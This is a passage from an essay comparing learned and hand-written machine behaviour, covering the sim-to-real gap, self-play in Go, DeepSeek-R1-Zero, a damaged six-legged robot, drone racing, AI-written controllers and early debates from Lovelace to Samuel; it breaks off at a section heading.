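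A policy that does well in a simulator often does worse in reality, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Simulators leave things out, such as the gradual wear in a robot's motors. Learning by trial tends to widen the gap because it selects for high scores, including mistakenly high ones. Suppose two gaits both reach 0.20 metres per second in reality, but one reaches 0.28 in the simulator and the other 0.15. The algorithm will keep the first, although it is no faster in reality. When an algorithm chooses among thousands of gaits, the winner will probably be one whose speed the simulator overestimates.

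Javed describes how engineers usually deal with this. They train a policy in the simulator, find that it doesn't work well enough in reality, correct the simulator and train again. They can also use domain randomization, which varies the simulated friction, weights and motor strengths from trial to trial so that only a policy that copes with the whole range scores well. This protects only against errors in the quantities that engineers think to vary, and a robot trained to walk on both ice and rubber may be slower on each than one trained for that surface alone.

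### Playing against a copy

Board games have no sim-to-real gap. A program that applies the rules of Go correctly is a perfect simulator of Go, so the learner needs only a suitable opponent. When Brooks trained his simulated matchboxes against perfect play, they never won, so they had no wins to learn from. In self-play, a policy plays against a copy of itself. The two sides are equally strong, so both win often, and the opponent improves as the policy does.

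The London laboratory DeepMind used self-play in AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had none to copy and started with random moves. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that learning purely through self-play raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Elo ratings predict that a player 1,300 points behind an opponent will win about one game in 1,800.

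Much of that gain came from other changes to the program. In their 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues also rated an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master. It had most of AlphaGo Zero's design but started from human games and used some hand-made descriptions of the board. AlphaGo Master was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. That 327-point difference means AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of their games, so the human examples were unnecessary and may even have been a handicap. AlphaGo Zero learned instead from 29 million games against itself.

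Self-play works best in a contest with known rules and a clear winner. A robot learning to cross rough ground has no opponent whose role a copy of itself could play, and a student of mathematics doesn't need an opponent.

### Checking answers by computer

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer even when nobody has written out a good way to reach it. DeepSeek relied on this in January 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that works through problems step by step. The model tried to solve such problems and received a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. For programming problems, the computer could check the answer by running the code.

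*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, adds that the model also earned a reward for following a set format that separated its reasoning from its answer. Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this stage and went straight to GRPO, so nobody showed the model how to break a problem into steps or when to check a result. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that, according to DeepSeek, the model learned strategies such as verifying its own work.

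DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. The exam's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so they are simple to mark. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the model's score as 15.6% before the training and 71.0% after it. The score rose to 86.7% when the model answered each problem many times and DeepSeek counted only its most common answer. The version of the study published in *Nature* that September gives a higher single-answer score, 77.9%, according to a press release from Nature Asia.

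R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, which is unsurprising because the reward depended on neither readability nor language. For its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added training on worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that this model scored 79.8% on the same test. This is only two points above R1-Zero's score in *Nature*, so human demonstrations seem to have improved readability more than accuracy on this test.

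Although reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero no worked solutions, the model had already learned from an enormous number of other examples. It started as DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. People wrote most of that text, which would have included a great deal of mathematics.

The earlier training also made the rewards useful, because GRPO needs some correct answers to learn from. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, at least one of eight attempts will be correct about 74% of the time. A network that started with random parameters would produce gibberish and almost never earn a reward. DeepSeek therefore showed that a model with broad knowledge can improve at reasoning without demonstrations, which is a much weaker result than learning mathematics from nothing.

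Learning by trial can also produce examples for other systems to copy. DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate its large model's solutions, and they did better than when trained with the same reinforcement learning. Once one system has found good answers by trial, training others to imitate them may take less computation than repeating the trials.

### A six-legged robot with a broken leg

A robot that has just lost a leg needs to find a new way to walk after only a few attempts, and its engineers may not have planned for that injury. Self-play and answer checkers don't help with this problem. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that lets a six-legged robot find a new way to walk. The robot practises in a simulator before any damage occurs, then uses a statistical model to choose what to try once it is damaged.

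The robot has 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its speed. Each gait is defined by a list of 36 numbers that sets how the joints move. Searching all 36 numbers on a damaged robot would take far too long, so Cully and colleagues sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six legs touches the ground. They allowed five values for each leg (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), which makes 15,625 types of gait.

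The MAP-Elites algorithm then searched for the fastest gait of each type, using a simulation of the undamaged robot. It started with random gaits and recorded each one's type and speed. After that, it repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed a copy at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if the map had no gait of that type or only a slower one. After 40 million simulated gaits, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held around 13,000 gaits.

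An ordinary hill-climbing algorithm would have kept only the fastest gait. MAP-Elites also keeps slower gaits if they are the best of their type, such as one that hardly uses the middle-left leg. That gait is of little use to an undamaged robot but becomes valuable when that leg is missing.

When the robot's speed drops, it tries the gait that was fastest in the simulator. It then uses the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits, with a statistical model called a Gaussian process. After a single trial of gait a, and ignoring measurement error, the new prediction for any gait x is:

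predicted speed of x = simulated speed of x + k × (measured speed of a − simulated speed of a)

Here k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 1 for identical types down to almost 0 for very different ones. Suppose the robot tries gait A, which reached 0.32 metres per second in the simulator, and manages only 0.04. The correction is −0.28, and with some invented similarities the predictions change as follows:

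| Gait | Simulated speed | Similarity to A | Prediction after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

A's failure has almost ruled out B as well, before the robot has tried it. The robot also tracks how uncertain each prediction is. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each gait's predicted speed and tries the gait with the highest total next. That gait is C, which has both the highest predicted speed and the greatest uncertainty because A's failure provides little information about it. The robot stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed it predicts for any gait in the map. If C reached 0.21, the search would end after two trials.

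Cully and colleagues tested the real robot in six conditions and compared it with a standard hand-designed gait. They ran 40 experiments in each condition, and the table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
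| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. Most runs took 3 to 16 trials and 24 to 134 seconds, so the claim that robots can adapt "in less than two minutes" holds for most runs but not all. The same method allowed a robotic arm with broken or jammed joints to drop a ball into a bin, usually after fewer than ten trials.

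The map was essential. When Cully and colleagues applied the standard version of the statistical method directly to the 36 numbers, it found no working gaits. The results also show why simulation alone isn't enough. Even the undamaged robot needed a median of three trials, though one would have been enough if the fastest simulated gait had performed as predicted. The method handles this by treating the simulated speeds as first guesses and learning how far off they are.

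This method also partly addresses the problem of rare cases. With a varied stock of gaits and a way to measure its speed, the robot could adapt to an injury without diagnosing it or being given a list of injuries and a plan for each. The designers chose how to sort the gaits, but the results were similar when they used six measures picked at random from a list of 63. The robot would still be unable to recover from an injury if no type of gait in the map worked with it.

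### Seconds, hours and centuries of practice

Large game-playing systems have needed far more practice. DeepMind reported in 2019 that each version of AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had played for the equivalent of up to 200 years during 14 days of training. OpenAI's system for playing another video game, Dota 2, went through about 45,000 years of play in ten months. Alec Koppel, a researcher quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army research leads to more effective training model for robots* (2020), considers thousands of simulated years of training unsuitable for ground robots, whose data are costly to collect.

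The comparison with 66 seconds is a little unfair, because Cully's robot practised in a simulator too. Its real trials took about eight seconds each, and its 40 million simulated trials would add up to roughly ten years of walking if they were as long. The method shortened learning on the real robot by doing most of it beforehand in simulation, and one map can be used for every robot of the same design.

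Robots can also learn directly on hardware, without a simulator. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on tasks such as fitting memory into a computer's circuit board and flipping an object in a pan. The arms learned most of the tasks in one to two and a half hours of practice, with success rates close to 100%. People gave demonstrations at the start and took over to correct mistakes during training, so the arms did have examples to copy. But on average they succeeded about twice as often as arms that learned only by imitation. A few examples and a few hours of trials may therefore work better than a large amount of either, at least for short tasks where a camera can recognise success.

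### Two companies and two views of simulation

Silver and Sutton now lead separate companies that aim to build highly intelligent systems from experience instead of human data. They argued for this approach together in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), predicting that AI agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. They counted simulation environments among the technical ingredients already available, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

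Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Three of the six senior people it has since hired worked on AlphaStar with Silver.

Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Ineffable, write that Ineffable's system will learn without any human data "in a world built to teach it". NVIDIA, the chipmaker working with Ineffable on computing infrastructure, expects AI to move towards models that learn "through simulation and experience". These descriptions come from Ineffable's business partners, not from Silver, and neither partner says what the artificial world would contain. The descriptions fit Silver's record, since AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar both learned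 inside games.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with Javed in July 2026. He wants to build an agent that keeps learning while in use and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He is sceptical of artificial worlds, and argues in the Sequoia podcast that the real world is so complex that any simulation of it is "microscopic". For instance, no program can generate reliable data about what is going on in another person's mind.

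Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that this takes a large team of engineers to keep finding and correcting the simulator's mistakes. He thinks an agent should instead build its own simulator from experience, because it can then correct the simulator whenever a prediction fails, without waiting for a person to notice.

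Sutton also disagrees with many developers about what such a model should predict. Hu (2026), reporting in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* on a talk Sutton gave that July, describes him as critical of models that only simulate low-level physics. He wants a model that can predict, for example, whether taking a particular job would make someone happy.

The two companies therefore seem to differ mainly over who should build the simulator. A simulator can give Ineffable's system centuries of practice in weeks, as StarCraft did for AlphaStar. But people have to build it, so their knowledge and mistakes can influence what the system learns even if it never reads anything written by a human. The sim-to-real gap was zero in Go, and nobody knows how large it would be for a simulated laboratory or economy.

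Oak Lab's approach doesn't depend on a human-built simulator, but an agent in the real world gains only one year of experience per year. It would have to learn from far fewer trials than AlphaStar did, without forgetting old skills. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving each parameter its own learning rate, so that most barely change when the agent encounters something new, and regularly adding units with random weights to the network.

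An agent with a good model of its own could make up for some of the missing trials by practising inside it. Sutton says nobody has yet had a system learn a model and then plan with it. Javed limits that claim to models built from concepts the system discovered for itself. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because MuZero, which DeepMind researchers including Silver introduced in 2019, learned its own model of chess, Go and Atari video games and used it to plan. MuZero needed millions of games to do this, all of them inside exact simulators. Sutton has a design for an agent that would learn such models from ordinary experience, but he concedes that he can't yet build it in full and that human-level AI may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

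## The case for not specifying every behaviour

Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab disagree about simulators, but both companies would let learning settle most of what their systems do. The general argument for leaving behaviour unspecified has four premises:

1. People have skills that they cannot state as rules.
2. Designers cannot list every situation that a system will meet.
3. Search finds better behaviour than designers write.
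4. A system that can learn again copes with damage and change.

Philosophers, software engineers and roboticists have defended different parts of this argument. Each premise holds for only some tasks.

### Skills that people cannot state

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, for example, but usually can't say how.

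Polanyi had earlier used the example of a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. For a given lean, the radius of the curve that just balances the bicycle is proportional to the square of the speed. At a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed. Cyclists roughly follow this rule, although most have never heard of it.

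Programmers met the same difficulty when they built expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained by interviewing specialists. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) give this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" as a reason to automate the work of acquiring rules. They add that many tasks involving a series of decisions have neither a stock of examples nor a complete theory from which to derive the rules.

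People can follow a rule without being able to state it. Polanyi wrote down the rule for balancing a bicycle, but thought it useless to riders, who couldn't do the calculation in time and would fall off even if they could, because the rule leaves out other factors that matter in practice. A computer can do the calculation hundreds of times a second, and engineers can add the missing factors. They only need a rule that keeps the bicycle upright, whether or not cyclists use the same one.

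Polanyi's point supports learning from examples at least as much as learning by trial. Anyone who can recognise a face can label photographs, and face-recognition programs learned from labelled photographs. Trials become necessary when examples don't transfer to the learner, as with the muscle movements for saying "Paris", or when nobody performs the task well enough to be worth copying.

### Situations that nobody listed

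In 2011, some drivers in Japan saw a tsunami wave coming along the road, made U-turns and drove away. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Expecting the Unexpected* to argue that engineers can't predict everything a self-driving car or hospital delivery robot will encounter.

Proponents give five reasons for not specifying every behaviour in advance. People will invent new objects after the system is built. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Owners will use the system in places its developers don't know. Attackers look for the weaknesses that nobody prepared for. Finally, conditions combine in too many ways to check. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, roadworks or a dead sensor, have more than a billion combinations, and checking one per second would take 34 years.

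A designer can cover a situation without listing it, though. Zobrist's six lines for noughts and crosses cover every position because the last one begins with "otherwise". Marron and colleagues recommend general rules of this kind, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". A car on a motorway could follow this rule by reducing its speed, and a factory vehicle by stopping at once. Marron and colleagues also suggest learning from experience, but most of their other proposals are for abilities designed in advance. For example, a robot could prod an unknown object to find out whether it is an empty box, notice that its last action had no effect, copy what other drivers are doing or ask a person for help.

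Engineers want the system to respond correctly the first time it meets a new situation. A self-driving car caught in a tsunami, for example, has no earlier tsunamis to learn from, so learning by trial would come too late. A policy trained beforehand is similarly limited, because its training covered only the situations its engineers thought to simulate.

General rules have a weakness: they use words like "danger" that need defining. Marron and colleagues leave the sensor readings that count as danger to be defined separately, and a definition in terms of camera pixels is the sort Polanyi thought people couldn't supply. A car may therefore need to learn to recognise danger, as well as have a written rule for what to do next. This is a good reason to learn part of the behaviour, but not all of it.

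### An antenna and a racing drone

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote the algorithm, which produced wire shapes that looked like mangled paper clips.

A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, with four wires wound into a helix. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas had an efficiency of 38%, and a pair of evolved ones reached 93%. The evolved design also took less work, about three person-months compared with five for the conventional one.

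This is good evidence that search can beat a competent professional, at least where a simulator is accurate and the score is easy to calculate. But it compares one search with one contractor's design, and an antenna has no policy for choosing actions. Drone racing is a better test because the drone must choose actions many times a second.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of flying a four-rotor drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. Two are forms of optimal control, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the drone and a computer uses it to calculate the actions that best meet a set objective. In trajectory tracking, the computer spends hours planning the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at every moment, and the drone then tries to keep to that timetable. Contouring control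 follows a planned path without a timetable, balancing progress along the path against distance from it.

The third controller was a neural network trained in simulation with a policy gradient. Its reward at each step was

reward = (previous distance to the gate − new distance) − 0.01 × rotation rate

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. A drone that gets 0.2 metres closer to the gate while rotating at 5 radians per second therefore earns 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Nothing in this reward refers to a planned path.

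All three methods used the same simplified model of the drone for planning or training. Song and colleagues then tested them in a simulation based on that model, in a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the percentage of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
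| Realistic simulation | No laps, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No laps, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simplified simulation, the optimal controllers were slightly faster than the learned policy but finished far less often. Outside that simulation, the learned policy was the fastest and most reliable.

Reinforcement learning might have outperformed optimal control because it was better at optimising a given objective, or because it could use a better objective. To test the first explanation, Song and colleagues trained a network to follow the planned timetable, using the same objective function as the optimal controller. The network followed the timetable less closely than the controller did, so learning had no advantage as a method of optimisation. They then used the same learning algorithm to train two networks, one to follow the timetable and the other to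 get closer to the next gate. Both flew well in the simplified simulation, but in the realistic one the network trained to follow the timetable failed, while the other passed every gate.

A drone with a weakening battery falls behind its timetable, and a controller that minimises the gap will then cut corners or attempt manoeuvres that the drone can't perform. A drone that earns reward for approaching the next gate has no timetable to catch up with. Optimal control can't use this reward directly, because its calculations have to finish in a fraction of a second and need a mathematically simpler objective.

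*Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on driving at the limit of tyre grip, reviews similar results and calls reinforcement learning the strongest approach demonstrated so far. One of its examples is a policy that set superhuman lap times in the racing game *Gran Turismo*. The reward was progress along the centre of the track, with a penalty for hitting walls. This is much the same objective as in contouring control, but training optimised it directly, without an intermediate planner.

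The drone comparison is less one-sided than the table suggests, because engineers can make the optimal controllers reliable by flying the drone more slowly. Earlier work achieved 6.12 seconds with trajectory tracking, at a success rate of 100%, and 5.8 seconds with contouring control. The learned policy's 5.35 seconds is 13% and 8% faster than these times, but it failed in 15% of its flights on that drone. On a more powerful drone, it completed all 15 laps. The experiment also compares the learned policy with one that a computer calculates from an engineer's model, so it doesn't directly measure how well a person could do by writing rules.

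### Races against people

In June 2022, Song and colleagues raced their policy against three champion human pilots, who had practised on the track for a week. The policy, trained for ten minutes on an ordinary workstation, set the best lap times. However, it had an unfair advantage because cameras around the hall measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delft University of Technology team's drone, which has one camera, motion sensors and a small neural network that sets the motor speeds 500 times a second. In April 2025, it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), no autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition before.

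The Delft drone's fastest time for two laps was 16.56 seconds. The next fastest entrant, human or autonomous, had a best time of 19.14 seconds in the heats that Bahnam and colleagues list. But speed didn't decide every race. In five heats, only one side has a recorded time, and a human won three of these, including two against autonomous drones. In the final, neither the Delft drone nor its human opponent has a recorded finishing time.

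The Delft team trained several policies and found that the faster ones crashed more. A cautious policy completed 88% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial completed five out of seven. Both of its crashes happened when a sharp turn overloaded the motion sensor. The engineers fixed this with a hand-written correction that discards the sensor's readings when they disagree too much with a model of the drone. They also wrote much of the procedure that works out the drone's position from the corners of the gates, so the drone that beat the champions combined learned and hand-written parts.

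In the next season's final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The drone often led early, but it clipped a gate in the deciding heat and couldn't recover. It had been the fastest autonomous entrant, with a lap of 12.032 seconds to Delft's 12.832 (Bernama, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*, 2026). Search has found ways to fly faster than the best pilots can, but the pilots are still better at dealing with mishaps.

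### Damage and change

After being damaged, Cully's six-legged robot found a new gait in a median of eight trials, which is strong evidence that relearning can deal with damage. Similarly, when NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the antenna team changed how it scored designs and evolved a new antenna in about a month.

The Delft team also relearned part of its system between flights. A crash or repair could shift the camera, and a two-degree error in its angle misplaces a gate ten metres away by 35 centimetres. After a repair, the team flew the track with a cautious policy. A program then tried different camera angles and scored each by how well the predicted gate outlines matched the recorded images. In a test on real flight data, 40 attempts brought the angles to within a degree of a separate calibration.

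Each of these cases allowed time to experiment, but a drone at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres in a second and can't run eight trials to learn how to fly with a broken propeller. The policies that Song's and Delft's teams raced were frozen, so they could handle change only as far as their training had prepared them. During Delft's fastest lap, some forces differed from the simulator's by more than 30%, and the drone stayed under control because its training had varied the physics so widely. Kim's opponent fared worse, and a member of its team told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make it lose control.

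Engineers can write responses in advance to damage they foresee. In 2014, Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea at ETH Zurich published control rules that keep a four-rotor drone in the air after it loses one, two or three propellers. Relearning by trial is most useful when nobody foresaw the damage and the machine can survive a few failed attempts.

### Rules written by AI

If a machine can write the rules, it matters less that people find them hard to write. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. In each session, a model had an hour to write a Python program that controlled a simulated machine. The test forbade neural networks and gradient-based learning. A separate grader then ran the program from starting conditions the model hadn't seen.

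The models passed 123 of 131 sessions (94%) on ten of the machines, which included a pendulum, a lunar lander and a line of 20 vehicles. They passed 92 of 199 (46%) on the other three, which were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The gap is partly because Sonnet, the weakest model, attempted only the legged machines. The other models passed 69 of 132 sessions (52%) on those.

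Wei and colleagues sorted most of the programs by method:

| Machines | Method | Sessions | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that must agree or line up | Each member moves towards its neighbours | 18 | 18 |
| Pendulum and cart | Swing up by adding energy, then balance | 12 | 12 |
| Robot arm and vehicle line | Cancel the known forces, then correct errors | 12 | 12 |
| Vehicle line | Cooperative cruise control | 53 | 47 |
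| Crowd leaving a room | Keep-apart rules | 9 | 9 |
| Legged machines | SIMBICON | 71 | 43 |
| Legged machines | Raibert's foot placement | 42 | 20 |
| Legged machines | Rhythm generator | 29 | 8 |
| Legged machines | Simulate many possible actions at each step | 14 | 0 |
| Legged machines | Linear formula with searched gains | 13 | 7 |
| Legged machines | Capture point (step to where the body can stop) | 7 | 4 |

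These are all textbook methods. SIMBICON, published in 2007, moves a walking figure through a short cycle of target poses. It adjusts the hip of the swinging leg by a weighted sum of the body's speed and the distance between its centre of mass and the standing foot, so a figure toppling forwards puts its next foot further forward. The method that simulates many actions at each step never passed because it exceeded the grader's time limit.

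Three of the tasks, the hopper, walker and humanoid, required a program to cover a set distance and score at least 90% as high as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The models met both requirements in one of nine sessions on the hopper, three of nine on the walker and three of nine on the humanoid. Their best programs scored 98% of the network's result on the hopper, 112% on the walker and 113% on the humanoid. Each comparison network came from a single training run, so better-trained networks might have set a higher standard.

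Most of these fast programs fell over when the grader changed the physics. When the task required robustness as well as speed, two of nine humanoid sessions produced a SIMBICON program that also withstood weaker motors, a slippery floor and a push of 75 newtons. A network trained on varied physics failed that task. With pushes of 100 newtons, a network trained on an even wider range of conditions stayed up in 95% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the best of the written programs, and none of the nine sessions passed.

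### Whether Polanyi's point still matters

These results weaken the premise about skills people cannot put into words. People cannot explain how they walk, but readable programs of tens to hundreds of lines can make a simulated humanoid walk as well as some trained networks. A model typically wrote one in half an hour to an hour, using a few hundred simulated runs, whereas the networks had learned from millions of steps. If models can write rules with this little time and simulation, the difficulty people have writing them is no longer a sufficient reason to train a network.

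The case for not specifying every behaviour is stronger when a system must interpret images or sound. The legged machines' programs received joint angles and speeds as numbers, but Delft's drone had to find gates in blurred images and used a learned network to do so. Nothing in Wei's experiment suggests that a model could replace that network with readable rules.

The models also relied on methods that engineers had worked out over decades. Wei and colleagues tried a less familiar machine, a soft arm that bends under air pressure, and all 27 sessions passed. But the methods for it were in the research literature too. In seven of nine sessions on the hardest version, the program estimated the strength of each air chamber from earlier movements so it could compensate for a weak one. This is a written rule for adapting to damage, so it also weakens the claim that only learning makes such adaptation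 possible.

The models that wrote the rules were themselves produced by learning. No programmer wrote down how to choose between SIMBICON and foot placement, or how to debug a walking robot. Polanyi's point that we know more than we can tell may now apply more to the models that write the rules than to the rules themselves.

### Readable rules found by trial

Several of the best programs in Wei's experiment were learned partly by trial. The only hopper program to match the network, and two of the three walker programs that did so, were linear formulas whose gains the model had found by running its own search. Anyone can read these formulas, but they were as brittle as the networks they matched.

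Grefenstette and colleagues had built a system of this mixed kind by 1990. Their program, SAMUEL, learned to steer a simulated plane away from a missile. Six sensors reported quantities such as the missile's distance and speed, and their readings could combine in more than 25 million ways. A genetic algorithm kept a population of plans, each a complete set of if-then rules, and made new plans by exchanging rules between successful ones. A plan scored 1,000 points if the plane escaped, and otherwise ten points for each second the plane survived.

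One of the rules, in plain English, is to turn the plane by 90 degrees if its last turn was between 0 and 45 degrees, 4 to 14 seconds have passed, the missile's distance is between 500 and 1,400, and its heading and speed lie within certain ranges. Anyone can understand this rule, but it doesn't explain why the minimum distance is 500 instead of 400. Reading it also isn't enough to predict what the plane will do, because several rules may apply at once. The program then chooses between their actions at random, favouring those with a better record.

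AI models can now revise such rules with some understanding of what went wrong. In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), 21 models designed simulated robots that try to push each other off a raised ring. Each model designed the robot's body and wrote a Python program to control it. In one arrangement, the model produced ten designs without feedback. In another, it revised its design ten times and received a full record of the matches after each attempt. In a third, it could run its own experiments.

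For 15 of the 21 models, the best robot came from revising designs with match records. GPT-6 Astra's best robot had an Elo rating of 1,352 without feedback and 1,539 with it, so the second should beat the first in about three matches out of four. The models also revised the robots' bodies, so better rules account for only part of the gain. Kimi K3's first five designs won two of 15 qualifying matches. It then changed both the wheels and the controller, and the sixth design won all three of its matches.

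One revision shows how a model's changes differ from random mutation. After finding in a match record that its robot had driven over the edge, Claude Fable 5 changed the controller, which had been braking at a fixed distance from the edge, to limit the robot's speed based on its braking distance. A robot that can slow down by 4 metres per second every second needs half a metre to stop from 2 metres per second, but two metres to stop from 4 metres per second. Braking one metre from the edge would therefore be earlier than necessary in the first case and too late in the second. SAMUEL could have reached a similar result only by trying many numbers.

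Of the revised controllers, 63% had rules grouped into named modes, such as "chase" and "flank", with conditions for switching between them. The names help a reviewer, but the longest controller that Tiwary and colleagues mention has 1,700 lines, and its behaviour in a match would not be obvious even to someone who had read them all.

How a behaviour is found is separate from how a system stores it. Trial and error can produce a neural network, a set of controller gains or a page of Python. In Song's result, the learned drone's advantage came from an objective close to the real task, and a search over readable programs can use such an objective too. The case for leaving behaviour to search therefore applies to more than neural networks.

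### From some behaviour to all of it

The argument has four premises: some skills are hard to write down, some situations are missing from every list, some searches find better solutions than the designers do, and some damaged machines recover by learning again. If all four hold, some behaviour is better learned, but not necessarily all of it, because each premise concerns only particular tasks.

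The stronger conclusion requires learning to be better even where people know a good rule, and the evidence is against this. Zobrist's list never loses when it moves first, and the standard rule for making a group agree passed 18 times out of 18. Training a policy for either task would use trials to find something an engineer can look up. Delft's engineers could have tried to train a network to cope with an overloaded sensor, but a short written correction was enough.

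Designers may also want a response that doesn't depend on the score. When a race official presses a stop button, the drone should land, whatever that does to its lap time. Engineers can program that command separately and let it override the learned policy. For each part of a system, they can choose between a written rule and learned behaviour by asking whether anyone knows a good rule, whether a score captures what they want, and whether the failures that learning requires are acceptable.

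## Whether the algorithm invents behaviour or only selects it

NASA's algorithm found an antenna design that its engineers had not drawn, and AlphaGo Zero learned openings that nobody had taught it. But people chose what each search could try and how to score the results. One can therefore argue that the algorithms invented nothing and only picked from options people had given them, and a version of this argument is older than electronic computers.

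### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) quotes this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and replies that machines often surprised him. He admits that this was usually because he had calculated carelessly, but he thinks his critics wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to new numbers from its earlier ones. The program learned nothing, so even a program made entirely of written rules can be hard to predict.

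Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards that would make it more likely to repeat whatever had led to them. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and Turing thought this made Lovelace's view look strange. He expected readers to object that a machine's rules can't change, because they must already cover everything that could happen to it. He answered that permanent rules can govern how temporary ones change, and suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. In Michie's matchbox machine, for example, the procedure for adding and removing beads stayed the same while the number of beads changed.

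### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, two scientists argued about a machine that did learn. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was a type of draughts program, developed at IBM, that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that such programs showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted features of a position. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would do so too late to stop it doing harm.

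Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He still disagreed two decades later, calling Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani (Samuel, 1981).

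### What Samuel supplied and what the program found

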